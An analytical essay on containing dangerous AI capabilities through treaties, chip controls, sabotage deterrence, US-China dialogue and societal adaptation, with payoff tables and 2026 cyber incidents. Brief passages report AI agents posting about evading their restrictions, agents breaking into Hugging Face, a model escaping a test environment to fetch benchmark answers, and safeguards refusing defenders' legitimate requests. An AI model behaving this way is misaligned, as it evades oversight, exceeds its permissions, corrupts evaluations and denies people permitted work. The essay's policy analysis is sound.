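The economist Robin Hanson objected that a world government would be dangerous because one disastrous policy could ruin everyone, whereas separate countries are unlikely to all make the same mistake at once. Bostrom acknowledges that the powers he describes could help a tyranny last. Bostrom's urn metaphor also understates the importance of inventions that protect people from other inventions, although he recommends developing those first.

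Current hacking models can do serious damage, but they don't look like a black ball, because people can usually repair computers and restore data. A model that let many people start a pandemic would come much closer. Even then, Bostrom's argument would justify worldwide policing only if less drastic defences were inadequate and the policing would work.

### Frontier models and older capabilities

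The case for worldwide controls is strongest for frontier capabilities. The MIRI draft is meant to prevent superintelligence, which nobody has built and would probably take very large training runs with current methods. Inspectors could concentrate on big sites while a research ban slowed the spread to smaller ones. But the draft has to meet a much higher standard than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because its drafters think that one superintelligence, built by anyone, could kill everybody. The treaty has been valuable even though four states outside it have nuclear weapons.

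Export controls on chips are also suited to restricting frontier AI. Even if some chips are smuggled, the controls can slow a rival's largest projects by leaving it with much less computing power than the leaders. Smuggling has given Chinese developers a lot of computing power, but Chinese companies legally owned only about 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

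Hendrycks and colleagues mostly want to contain a fixed level of capability, namely AI that terrorists could use as a weapon. Their chip controls would become less effective each year, as reaching that level took fewer chips. Protecting and withholding model weights would work for longer, but only until some developer published an equivalent model. Their proposed ban on publishing models with expert-level virology capabilities would prevent this for virology, provided every capable developer obeyed it.

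A training treaty would come too late to contain hacking at the level of Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are already public, and the MIRI drafters accept that governments can't stop people from using weights released before the treaty. Their limit on further training wouldn't protect the safeguards in those models either, because removing safeguards takes far fewer than 10²² operations. A treaty could still delay more dangerous capabilities that no public model has yet.

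## Why would a state or a developer hold out?

A treaty to limit training would require governments and companies to give up something they want. Polio campaigns rarely have this problem. Pakistan gains nothing from having the virus, so it would save only money and effort by stopping short of elimination. A model that is good at hacking is useful to whoever has it, and it may become more useful as others give theirs up.

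Suppose ten states have such a model and share equally an advantage worth 60, so each gets 6. If nine of them give up the model, the last may get the whole 60. (These numbers, like the payoffs in the tables below, are illustrative.) Rich countries can persuade the last country with polio to eradicate it by covering its costs. But the payment needed to persuade the last state with a hacking model could rise each time another state gives its model up.

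### One payoff changes the game

Barrett's four games apply to AI if two states, A and B, each decide whether to build a dangerous capability or refrain. In the first table, each state gets 0 if both build it and 4 if both refrain, because refraining avoids an expensive race and the risk that criminals will get the capability. If only one state builds it, that state gets 6 and the other, now vulnerable, loses 3.

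| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 4, 4 | −3, 6 |
| A builds | 6, −3 | 0, 0 |

If B refrains, A gets 6 by building and 4 by refraining. If B builds, A gets 0 by building and loses 3 by refraining. A therefore does better by building in either case. B reasons the same way, so both build and get 0, when they could have had 4 each by refraining.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Barrett describes, but A wants an advantage over B, whereas a country that holds out against eradication wants to avoid a cost. An inspector who confirms that B has refrained also tells A that it could have that advantage to itself.

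Now suppose that the capability also endangers the state that has it, perhaps because the state might lose control of the model. This lowers the value of building alone from 6 to 3:

| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 4, 4 | −3, 3 |
| A builds | 3, −3 | 0, 0 |

A still builds if it expects B to build. But if it expects B to refrain, it now gets 4 by refraining and only 3 by building. The prisoner's dilemma has become a coordination game, and both states will refrain if each is confident enough that the other will. Because a state that refrains alone is vulnerable, A should refrain only if it thinks B is more than 75% likely to do so.

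In reality, the danger would also lower the payoffs in every outcome where B builds. But if B's model could cause a worldwide disaster, A faces that danger whether or not it builds its own, so the danger from B gives A little reason to refrain alone.

The other two games need no diplomacy. The next table gives A's payoffs in all four, and B's are the same with the roles reversed:

| Situation | Both refrain | Only A builds | Only B builds | Both build | What happens |
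|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capability does more good than harm | −2 | 2 | −3 | 0 | Both build, which is best for both |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 6 | −3 | 0 | Both build, but would prefer that both refrained |
| Coordination game | 4 | 3 | −3 | 0 | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| The capability is too dangerous to own | 4 | −1 | −3 | −5 | Both refrain without an agreement |

Ordinary programming help belongs in the first row. A chatbot that would teach anyone how to start a pandemic belongs in the last, since no government wants its own citizens to have such a chatbot. Most of the argument is about which capabilities belong in the two middle rows.

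### Advantage or loss of control?

People who mainly fear losing control of AI tend to see a coordination game, while people who mainly see military or commercial advantage tend to see a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the difference depends on how likely they think loss of control is. Suppose losing control of a model would lower each state's payoff by 100. In the first table, building alone is worth 2 more than mutual restraint, so a 2% chance of disaster cancels the advantage. A government that puts the chance at 0.1% would still expect to gain by building alone, but one that puts it at 10% would prefer that every state stop.

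Two governments that agree on the danger may still race. Suppose states A and B would each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster if they built the technology, and each would lose 100 in a disaster and 20 by falling behind. If B refrains, A should too. But if B builds, the chance of disaster is already 10%, and A's own programme raises it to 19%. The extra nine percentage points add 9 to A's expected loss, which is less than the 20 it would lose by falling behind, so A builds.

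Hendrycks and colleagues expect officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative is to fall behind a rival. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where some scientists feared that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton would accept that risk only if it was no more than three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues think loss of control is highly likely if a state lets AI systems improve their successors at full speed. Even so, they don't expect a voluntary pause to work, because armed forces want some of the capabilities it would prohibit.

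Developers have had some trouble controlling their own systems. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026) describes how OpenAI's AI agents took over a disused German wiki and posted about 18,000 messages, some of them on how to get around their restrictions. Later, nearly 700 of the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform that hosts many open-weight models. These incidents make it more believable that a system could endanger its owner, but they were far too small to outweigh a large military advantage.

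US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the American side in talks with China about AI, puts more weight on the United States staying ahead, which he called "of utmost importance" in May 2026 (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

The two sides are partly talking about different capabilities. A government can use today's hacking models for spying or sabotage without much fear that the models will take over, so these models fit the prisoner's dilemma fairly well. Superintelligence fits the coordination game better, at least for governments that believe it could escape their control.

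### Who might hold out?

A rival great power is the hardest holdout to replace or ignore, because it can build the most advanced models itself and has armed forces and spies that want to use them. It may still agree to keep those models from everyone else. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty while keeping thousands of nuclear weapons.

Smaller states may hold out because they don't want to depend on a great power. Foreign customers lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 within days of getting it because of a US government order in June. A government that has a good open-weight model on its own computers doesn't face that risk. It may see a ban on open weights as a way to keep it dependent, even if the ban's supporters care only about terrorism.

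Some companies compete by publishing their models' weights. Unlike a state that wants a secret weapon, such a company gives its model to everyone, including its rivals, but it too can gain when others comply with a ban. If every other developer stopped publishing, it would attract all the customers who wanted a model they could run and alter themselves.

Terrorists and criminals have no reason to honour an agreement. But few of them can train a leading model, so for now they depend on what others publish, sell or fail to protect. An agreement with the companies and states that build these models can therefore keep the models from terrorists and criminals, at least until training becomes cheap enough for them to do it alone.

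### What Chinese developers did in 2026

Two Chinese companies took some precautions before publishing models that were good at hacking. One of them, Z.AI, delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. According to Axios, Z.AI said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity.

Z.AI argued that an open world "must also have an open shield", meaning that defenders need open models too. Hugging Face's experience gives this some support. When it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help, so it used Z.AI's open model GLM-5.2.

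But Z.AI also advertised that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of finding flaws. The security partners with early access had time to fix some flaws during the delay, but most defenders got no head start.

Moonshot made a more lasting change to Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing hacking material from its training data, which lowered the model's score on the company's own exploit test from 90.5% to 81.0%. Constantin reports that Moonshot did not want the release to extend what freely available models can do.

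The filtering roughly doubled the failure rate. But K3 had solved only a third of the tasks, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and published the rest. By Moonshot's own count, the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, but the released version did not. Moonshot avoided setting a new record for open models on this test. But this kind of restraint depends on competitors, because each time one of them publishes a better hacking model, Moonshot can publish a better one too without setting a new record.

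Restraint seems to have cost Moonshot little business. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The company also had reasons to look responsible. The White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and K3 had escaped from a test environment to look up the answers to a benchmark. Neither precaution shows that a Chinese developer would withhold a model altogether, which would cost much more.

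Publishing weights can help a company sell its services. Moonshot AI offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, so it had up to 12 days as the only supplier. It also sells a version that runs two to three times as fast. K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion parameters, so many customers who could legally download it would find it easier to pay Moonshot to run it. Others can run it themselves without sending confidential data to China, which makes a Chinese model easier to sell abroad. Publication also attracts outside programmers and puts pressure on the prices of closed American models.

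Open models serve the Chinese government's interests too. They spread Chinese technology abroad and give other countries an alternative to American suppliers. Chinese diplomats can present them as a contribution to development. The American government has also endorsed openness, at least on paper. In July the United States and China were among 21 Asia-Pacific economies that signed a statement backing open-source AI with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026).

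In October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or scientific papers. The controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces.

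The exemption makes sense, since an export licence can't bring back a published file. It also suggests that the government doesn't want to end open release. But open-source exports of the listed technologies would go through a simplified licensing process, which might let officials stop a particularly dangerous model before publication, depending on how they use it. The ministry named preventing misuse as one of its aims, but said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

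### American developers have incentives too

A ban on open weights would cost most leading American developers little, because they earn their money by selling access to closed models, and it would remove some of their cheapest competitors. This gives Chinese companies a reason to distrust these developers' warnings about open models, even if the warnings are correct.

Limits on training or selling advanced models would cost American developers much more. Each company fears losing customers to competitors if it waits, and OpenAI nearly matched Mythos Preview within weeks of Anthropic's decision to restrict it. Strict safeguards can also drive customers away, as happened when Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model.

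The US government has mostly relied on voluntary promises. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the leaders of six major American technology companies signed a voluntary accord in October to address concerns about AI. These promises can work if every company wants to be careful and only needs to know that the others will be too, but they are less useful if one company can win customers by breaking its promise.

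### What could bring holdouts in?

In a coordination game, assurance that B will refrain can be enough for A to refrain too. Inspections could raise A's confidence from, say, 60% to 90%, above the 75% that A needs in the second table. But governments fear that inspectors will steal secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine the code at a data centre and report only whether the code followed the rules. They call the idea speculative, and both sides would have to trust the AI inspector. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspections would have to come with some reward or penalty.

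Shared access to the benefits should appeal most to smaller states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear technology in return for restraint, and an AI agreement could offer reliable access to closed models for medicine, education and software defence. The June order makes reliable access harder to promise, because it showed that an American official can cut off foreign users almost overnight. A guarantee would be more believable if several countries hosted the models, but that would mean more copies of the weights to protect.

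Offering a rival access to a model works less well for hacking skills. A model that finds software flaws for the rival's defenders can also find them for its spies, so a great power would probably offer the fixes instead of the model.

Payment worked for smallpox partly because rich countries gained enough from eradication to cover other countries' costs. Two equal rivals would have to pay each other, and the payments would cancel out. Instead, each could leave a deposit with a neutral party and forfeit it if it built the capability. In the first table, a deposit worth more than 3 would make refraining the better choice whatever the other state did. A real deposit would have to match the value of a military advantage, and it would be useless if nobody could detect cheating.

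Paying companies may be more practical. A government could compensate a developer for keeping a dangerous model closed, or buy the model for its own defenders. But this would work only if every developer with an equivalent model accepted, and some might build dangerous models to get paid.

Trade penalties have to depend on what the holdout does. People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) reports that, shortly before China's internet conference in Wuzhen in November, the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. An order against all of a company's products gives it no particular reason to withhold its most dangerous one. MacCarthy proposes a rule that would give developers such a reason by admitting those who pass a safety review.

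Penalties also get weaker as the other side finds alternatives. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was probably many years behind. If so, access to better chips is still worth something to Chinese companies, but less than it was before China started trying to replace them.

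Liability would make a developer count the harm that its model does to others, but only up to what the company is worth. If a release has a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected damage is $100 million, which might persuade a company not to publish. But a company worth $5 billion has an expected loss of only $5 million. Insurance could close some of the gap. Plaintiffs would also have trouble proving which model an attacker used on a private computer, or collecting money from a developer with no assets in their country.

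### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think great powers will restrain each other through fear of sabotage. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither side starts a nuclear war because the other could still destroy it. If one state seemed close to gaining complete dominance through AI, or to losing control of it, its rivals would disable the project.

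Rival states could begin by spying, then bribe or threaten an employee to damage the training data, or hack the project so that the finished model worked badly. If that failed, they could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues believe great powers already face this threat, since large data centres are hard to protect. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in.

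The threat of sabotage could change the payoffs even without a treaty. Suppose sabotage would leave a state that builds alone with −4 instead of the 6 in the first table. A 20% chance of sabotage would reduce that state's average payoff to 4, the same as for mutual restraint. If the chance were any higher, the state would do better to refrain as long as the other state did too.

Critics of MAIM, including analysts at RAND, doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear retaliation follows an obvious attack, whereas sabotage would have to come before the danger appeared. AI usually improves gradually, with no obvious point when a project becomes intolerable. A government might attack too early because it had misread ordinary research, or too late because it had missed a secret project. The state it attacked might have nuclear weapons and treat the bombing of a data centre as the start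 of a war. Sabotage may also only delay a project and teach its owners to hide it better.

Hendrycks and colleagues, who don't want the standoff to last for decades, propose several ways to reduce these risks. Governments would agree in advance on how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals could tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. Inspections seem the most valuable of these measures, because a state that fears sabotage has a reason to show that it is doing nothing to provoke it. But the measures require much of the trust and clear communication that a treaty would.

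MAIM would do little to contain hacking models like those of 2026, because a rival that could damage a huge training run still can't sabotage a file that thousands of people have already downloaded. Hendrycks and colleagues intend MAIM to deter great powers seeking dominance, not terrorists.

### Do the United States and China agree about terrorists?

Keeping AI weapons from terrorists and criminals should be among the easiest goals for the United States and China to share. Both countries are potential targets, and neither would have to stop building advanced models. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue, Chan proposes common safety guidelines, exchanges of information about people who try to misuse models, and emergency communication channels. Without common guidelines, malicious users could choose whichever country's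 models had the weakest restrictions.

The Chinese contributors mostly agree, provided that any limits on access to AI are narrow. Qi Haotian argues in his reply to Chan that cooperation has to be compatible with economic development, and warns against broad limits on the spread of AI. Zheng Lefeng wants governments to concentrate on the most catastrophic uses and avoid denying others the technology altogether. Guidelines for chatbots would satisfy both contributors, but a ban on publishing the weights of capable models might not, since open models are one of the main ways poorer countries get access to advanced AI.

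Official talks began with the same goal. After President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May 2026, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to ensure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). He expected meetings to begin within four to eight weeks. In July, officials had still not settled the dates, participants or agenda, and China wanted technical discussions instead of political ones, according to Quartz (2026). The United States also suggested that American and Chinese developers could "police themselves" and share information, The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks* reports.

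Trump and Xi agreed in September on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). CBS News (2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*) found no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

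Bessent announced the launch of the dialogue in November, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Later that month, at a summit in Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination on safety and Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. Neither government has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

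The two governments have so far agreed to measures that require them to give up little. An incident channel helps both avoid a war neither wants, and keeping humans involved in military decisions doesn't limit which models they can build. These agreements haven't stopped the spread of model weights. Since the May summit, Chinese companies have published the weights of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone, including terrorists, can download.

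A shared fear of terrorism may not be enough to make the United States and China act together, because acting would hurt one more than the other. Suppose a joint ban on publishing dangerous weights would benefit each country by 4 units by preventing attacks, but the United States would lose 1 unit and China 5, since most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Together they would gain 2 units overall, but China would end up 1 unit worse off and refuse. The United States, which would gain 3, could offer China something worth between 1 and 3 units, such as easier access to chips, and both would be better off.

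In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. The United States has good reasons not to sell a rival the chips it needs to build more advanced models. But if it won't trade chips for Chinese restraint, it has to find something else that China wants at least as much as open models.

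## Can delay and defence do the work instead?

Governments that can't agree to contain a capability can still slow its spread and prepare for the harm it will do. They can start without China's agreement and without knowing where every chip is. Whether this is enough depends on how long the delay lasts and how much defenders can do in that time.

### Lengthening the adaptation buffer

An adaptation buffer, as Toner describes it, begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when the capability is widely available. Governments can lengthen it by keeping the most advanced models private, which delays the end, or by improving forecasts, which brings the beginning forward. Nobody can undo a forecast by publishing a model, but forecasts work badly when progress is uneven. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking, so anyone extrapolating from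 earlier models would have expected its abilities in about November 2026, not April.

To protect against hacking, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest models' abilities into widely used security software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biological weapons, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks sooner, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. She is not an expert in either field and offers these as examples.

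Some people argue that defenders will be safe as long as they have better models than attackers do. Toner thinks this will work in some cases. But a better model protects a hospital only if somebody uses it to check the hospital's systems and then installs the fixes.

Toner doesn't promise that adaptation will succeed. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she would not "particularly like our chances". She also limits her argument to misuse. She is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against an AI takeover, because people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools but none of living with machines more capable than themselves.

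### Reducing harm after a capability has spread

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ask how much harm a society can prevent if it assumes a capability will spread. They divide the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Export controls and keeping model weights private act on the first two stages. Adaptation acts on the other three, through what they call avoidance, defence and remedy.

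Their examples include terrorists using AI to attack infrastructure, and institutions gradually handing important decisions to AI systems:

| | Attack on infrastructure | Loss of control to AI decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance: make dangerous use harder or more costly | Agreements to trace and prosecute attackers | Limits on automating high-stakes decisions |
| Defence: stop the use from causing harm | AI tools that find and fix flaws; shared warnings | Human approval and careful audits |
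| Remedy: limit the damage afterwards | Backup power for hospitals; drills for restarting the grid | Removing harmful systems from important roles |

Several imperfect measures can together give good protection. If avoidance, defence and remedy each halved the expected harm from an attack, an eighth of it would remain. An organisation that did all three badly would be less protected.

Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement restrictions, and they recommend releasing models in stages to give people more time to adapt. They accept that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond, and that some damage may be irreversible. Societies took decades, for example, to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Their remedy for loss of control is less convincing than those for hacking, because it assumes that people can still remove the AI systems.

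The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on adaptation, which they call resilience. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that restrictions can contain a capability for a few months at most. Containing it for longer would require governments to control which models people may publish, and perhaps eventually where AI researchers may travel. If the restrictions then failed, a society that had relied on them would be badly prepared.

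Kapoor and Narayanan point out that computer security has already adapted to superhuman tools. For years, anyone has been able to download a fuzzer, a program that bombards software with unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers find flaws on a scale no person could match, but they have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because a person usually has to work out how to exploit a flaw that a fuzzer finds, while the best models can now do that too.

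Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect a smooth transition. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and AI might upset the balance between attack and defence again. They also admit that governments have done little to build resilience, which requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company with one order. This is a serious problem for their proposal, because a buffer is of little use if governments don't build defences in that time. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* blames the neglect partly on restriction itself, which it says has absorbed the resources and attention that long-term defence needs.

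Kapoor and Narayanan are more sceptical about loss of control than Toner or Bernardi and colleagues. In their original essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they oppose drastic measures based on fears of superintelligence. But they also say that they are describing the median outcome and can't be certain of their predictions. Resilience may be the right policy for that outcome but inadequate for a much worse one.

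### When is it still worth aiming at zero?

Barrett compared the cost of eradicating smallpox with the savings that followed. His reasoning extends to campaigns that may fail, or whose success may not last. Let C be the yearly cost of suppression and D the damage that still occurs each year. Reaching zero saves both, but staying there costs M a year for guards, inspections and the loss of harmless uses. If the campaign costs E and succeeds with probability q, and each year of success carries a chance h that containment breaks down, the expected gain is

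q(C + D − M)/(r + h) − E

where r is the discount rate. The chance of breakdown is added to the discount rate because a saving that may stop next year is worth less today, just as a delayed saving is. If q is 1 and M and h are both zero, the formula reduces to Barrett's smallpox calculation, in which the yearly benefit was divided by the discount rate.

The next table uses invented numbers, with C + D = 10 and r = 0.05. It compares a disease like smallpox with a capability that tends to leak, then improves the leaky case in one respect at a time:

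| Case | q | M | h | Gain before paying E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like smallpox | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 149 |
| Leaky | 0.2 | 6 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Leaky, but more likely to succeed | 0.8 | 6 | 0.5 | 5.8 |
| Leaky, but cheap to maintain | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Leaky, but long-lasting | 0.2 | 6 | 0.001 | 15.7 |

Making containment last longer helps most. A yearly breakdown chance of 0.5 means it lasts two years on average, an optimistic assumption compared with the five to seven months for the hacking models of 2026. If M, the burden of staying at zero, is as large as C + D, the campaign gains nothing even if it is certain to succeed. For AI, M should include the surveillance and abuse of power that enforcement might bring.

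Defence can easily be worth more than leaky containment. A better defence that permanently reduced C + D by 1, a tenth of the total, would be worth 1/0.05, or 20. If attackers had a 20% chance each year of finding a way round it and making it useless, it would still be worth 1/(0.05 + 0.2), or 4, compared with 1.5 for the leaky campaign.

Temporary containment also gives defenders time to prepare, a benefit the formula leaves out. Suppose two years of containment let them build a defence that permanently reduces later costs by 1 a year. Those savings would be worth about 18 today, or 3.6 after allowing for the campaign's 20% chance of success. This is more than twice what the leaky campaign saves directly, so most of the campaign's value would come from the delay.

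Someone who expects a very large D can reasonably support a campaign that will probably fail. If C + D is 1,000 instead of 10, the leaky campaign is worth about 361 before subtracting its cost. But greater danger also makes defence more valuable. Permanently preventing just 2% of that damage would be worth 400, so a large D favours containment over defence only if defence can prevent very little of the damage. The formula also treats damage as a yearly loss that a society can keep absorbing, so it fits hacking much better than a disaster that might kill everyone.

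### Hackers and defenders in October 2026

In October 2026, security researchers disclosed a series of serious software flaws within about a week. The best known were two flaws in PHP, the software behind around 70% of the world's websites. They could let an attacker take over the computer running a site. According to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026), researchers at Calif, a security company, had found a way to do this in early August with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Wiz, part of Google's cloud business, also used AI to find the flaws.

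Silcock (2026) explains in *Is this the new cyber normal?* that an audit had already identified one of these flaws in 2024. The PHP Foundation, which supports the software's development, set it aside because it had more pressing problems, its developers couldn't agree on a fix, and nobody could see how to exploit the flaw. AI models have made that decision much riskier.

A small group kept the flaws secret for about ten weeks while it prepared a fix, which changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. The secret came out about a day early. Details appeared on internet forums, Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit, and the software company Chainguard released corrected versions more than six hours before the agreed time. Silcock reports that attackers were already exploiting the flaws when the official fix came out. Many site owners had shut down their servers.

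Defenders can no longer count on much time once others know a flaw exists. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dan Lorenc of Chainguard, who said one of the researchers who first found a flaw in PHP told his company on a Friday that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard found the same problem independently that night. An attacker with a good model and the same hint might have found it too.

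In the same month, GitLab, which makes a platform for storing and developing code, fixed a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10.0. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) reports that it affected 12 years of releases that customers run on their own servers. Alpine Linux, a free operating system project, upgraded GitLab but remained exposed because its copy of Ruby, the programming language GitLab uses, had the same flaw. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) reports that the project discovered this after someone tried to break in, and that it had to rebuild the server.

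More disclosures do not necessarily mean more damage, because defenders can fix a flaw once they know about it. The PHP flaws were already dangerous before August, when almost nobody was addressing them. Their discovery was also roughly what supporters of adaptation hope for, since security researchers with advanced closed models found them and had ten weeks to prepare. The plan failed at the end because it had a small weakest-link problem, in that everyone who knew the secret had to keep it.

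Open-weight models make the period after a fix is published more dangerous. In the Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 built attacks using fixes Mozilla had already published. The latest attacks also relied on an unpublished flaw, which Ament and colleagues reported and Mozilla fixed. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until users can install them, and then releasing them faster. Firefox and Chrome already update weekly, but that may be too slow when an attack takes less than two days to build. The experiment doesn't show whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall, and Ament and colleagues make no claim about that.

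Silcock mentions sceptics who think people exaggerated the PHP danger. They argue that AI models often write "exploits" that only work under unrealistic conditions, such as when the attacker can already put files on the server. The reports of real attacks are evidence against this view, although they don't show how many attackers got in.

### Would an open release in April have been tolerable?

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, argued a few weeks before the disclosures that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and more than a month after its release he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He expected an open Mythos to speed up the growth in attacks without causing a sudden jump in danger. He had already warned in April, in Interconnects'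 *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, that a backlash against open models could weaken cybersecurity.

Lambert returned to the claim on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He largely stands by it but says he is nervous. He admits that he is not a security expert and that "fine" was too mild for readers who hadn't expected a turbulent period. He thinks technology companies are having to work much harder, but at the time of writing he had not seen public infrastructure fail.

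Some critics told Lambert that AI safety researchers had not forecast the true disaster he was arguing against. He replied with examples, including the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Mowshowitz, who had predicted "chaos", took the October disclosures as an early sign of worse to come. He reported that many people at a recent conference expected the internet to become severely hostile within 6 to 12 months. He advised readers to take basic precautions but not to panic.

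One weakness in Lambert's comparison is that selected defenders had already been using Mythos Preview to find flaws for nearly five months when GLM-5.3 arrived. If attackers had gained the same ability in April, that work would not yet have begun. A quiet September could therefore mean that the capability was never very dangerous, or that the delay had made it less so. It could also mean that attackers had broken into systems and no one had noticed yet.

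The October disclosures don't settle the argument either. Researchers used closed models to find the PHP flaws, so they are weak evidence about the harm from open weights. Lambert needs to worry about an attacker using an open model to exploit such a flaw before defenders know about it. A successful attack of that kind on a power grid would be strong evidence against his view, while another year without one would make his view much more plausible.

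Defenders also disagree about how much they gain from open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its own break-in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that another commentator, Papadatos, considers this overstated. But restrictions on closed models also hurt defenders. During the American withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, security leaders called for the government to lift the controls, saying they put defenders at a disadvantage, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

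### Why biology is different

A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days. Biological defences take much longer. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccines tested in large trials that December. This was exceptionally fast, but open-weight developers matched Mythos Preview in less time. Making enough vaccine for the world took even longer. Masks, better ventilation and early detection of outbreaks can help sooner, but somebody has to pay for them before the emergency.

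Stopping most attacks also helps less when the threat is a contagious pathogen. Suppose 20 groups attempt an attack and defenders stop 18 of them. If the groups are hackers attacking separate companies, the defenders have prevented about 90% of the damage. If the groups are trying to start a pandemic, the defenders may have prevented very little, because one pathogen can spread around the world.

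Kapoor and Narayanan think resilience applies to biology much as it does to hacking. They are right that governments can make the physical steps of an attack harder without restricting AI, which would also help against attackers who never used AI. But their comparison with hacking makes the problem look easier than it is, because defenders against a pandemic have less time and can tolerate fewer failures.

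There is little public evidence on how much open-weight models help with biological weapons. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the safeguards of the American models it was compared with. This measures what the model will discuss, not whether a novice could make a weapon with its help. But in 2025, several companies couldn't rule out that their closed models would give novices such help. If open-weight models are only months behind in biology, as they are in general ability, then open-weight models as capable as those closed models are probably already public.

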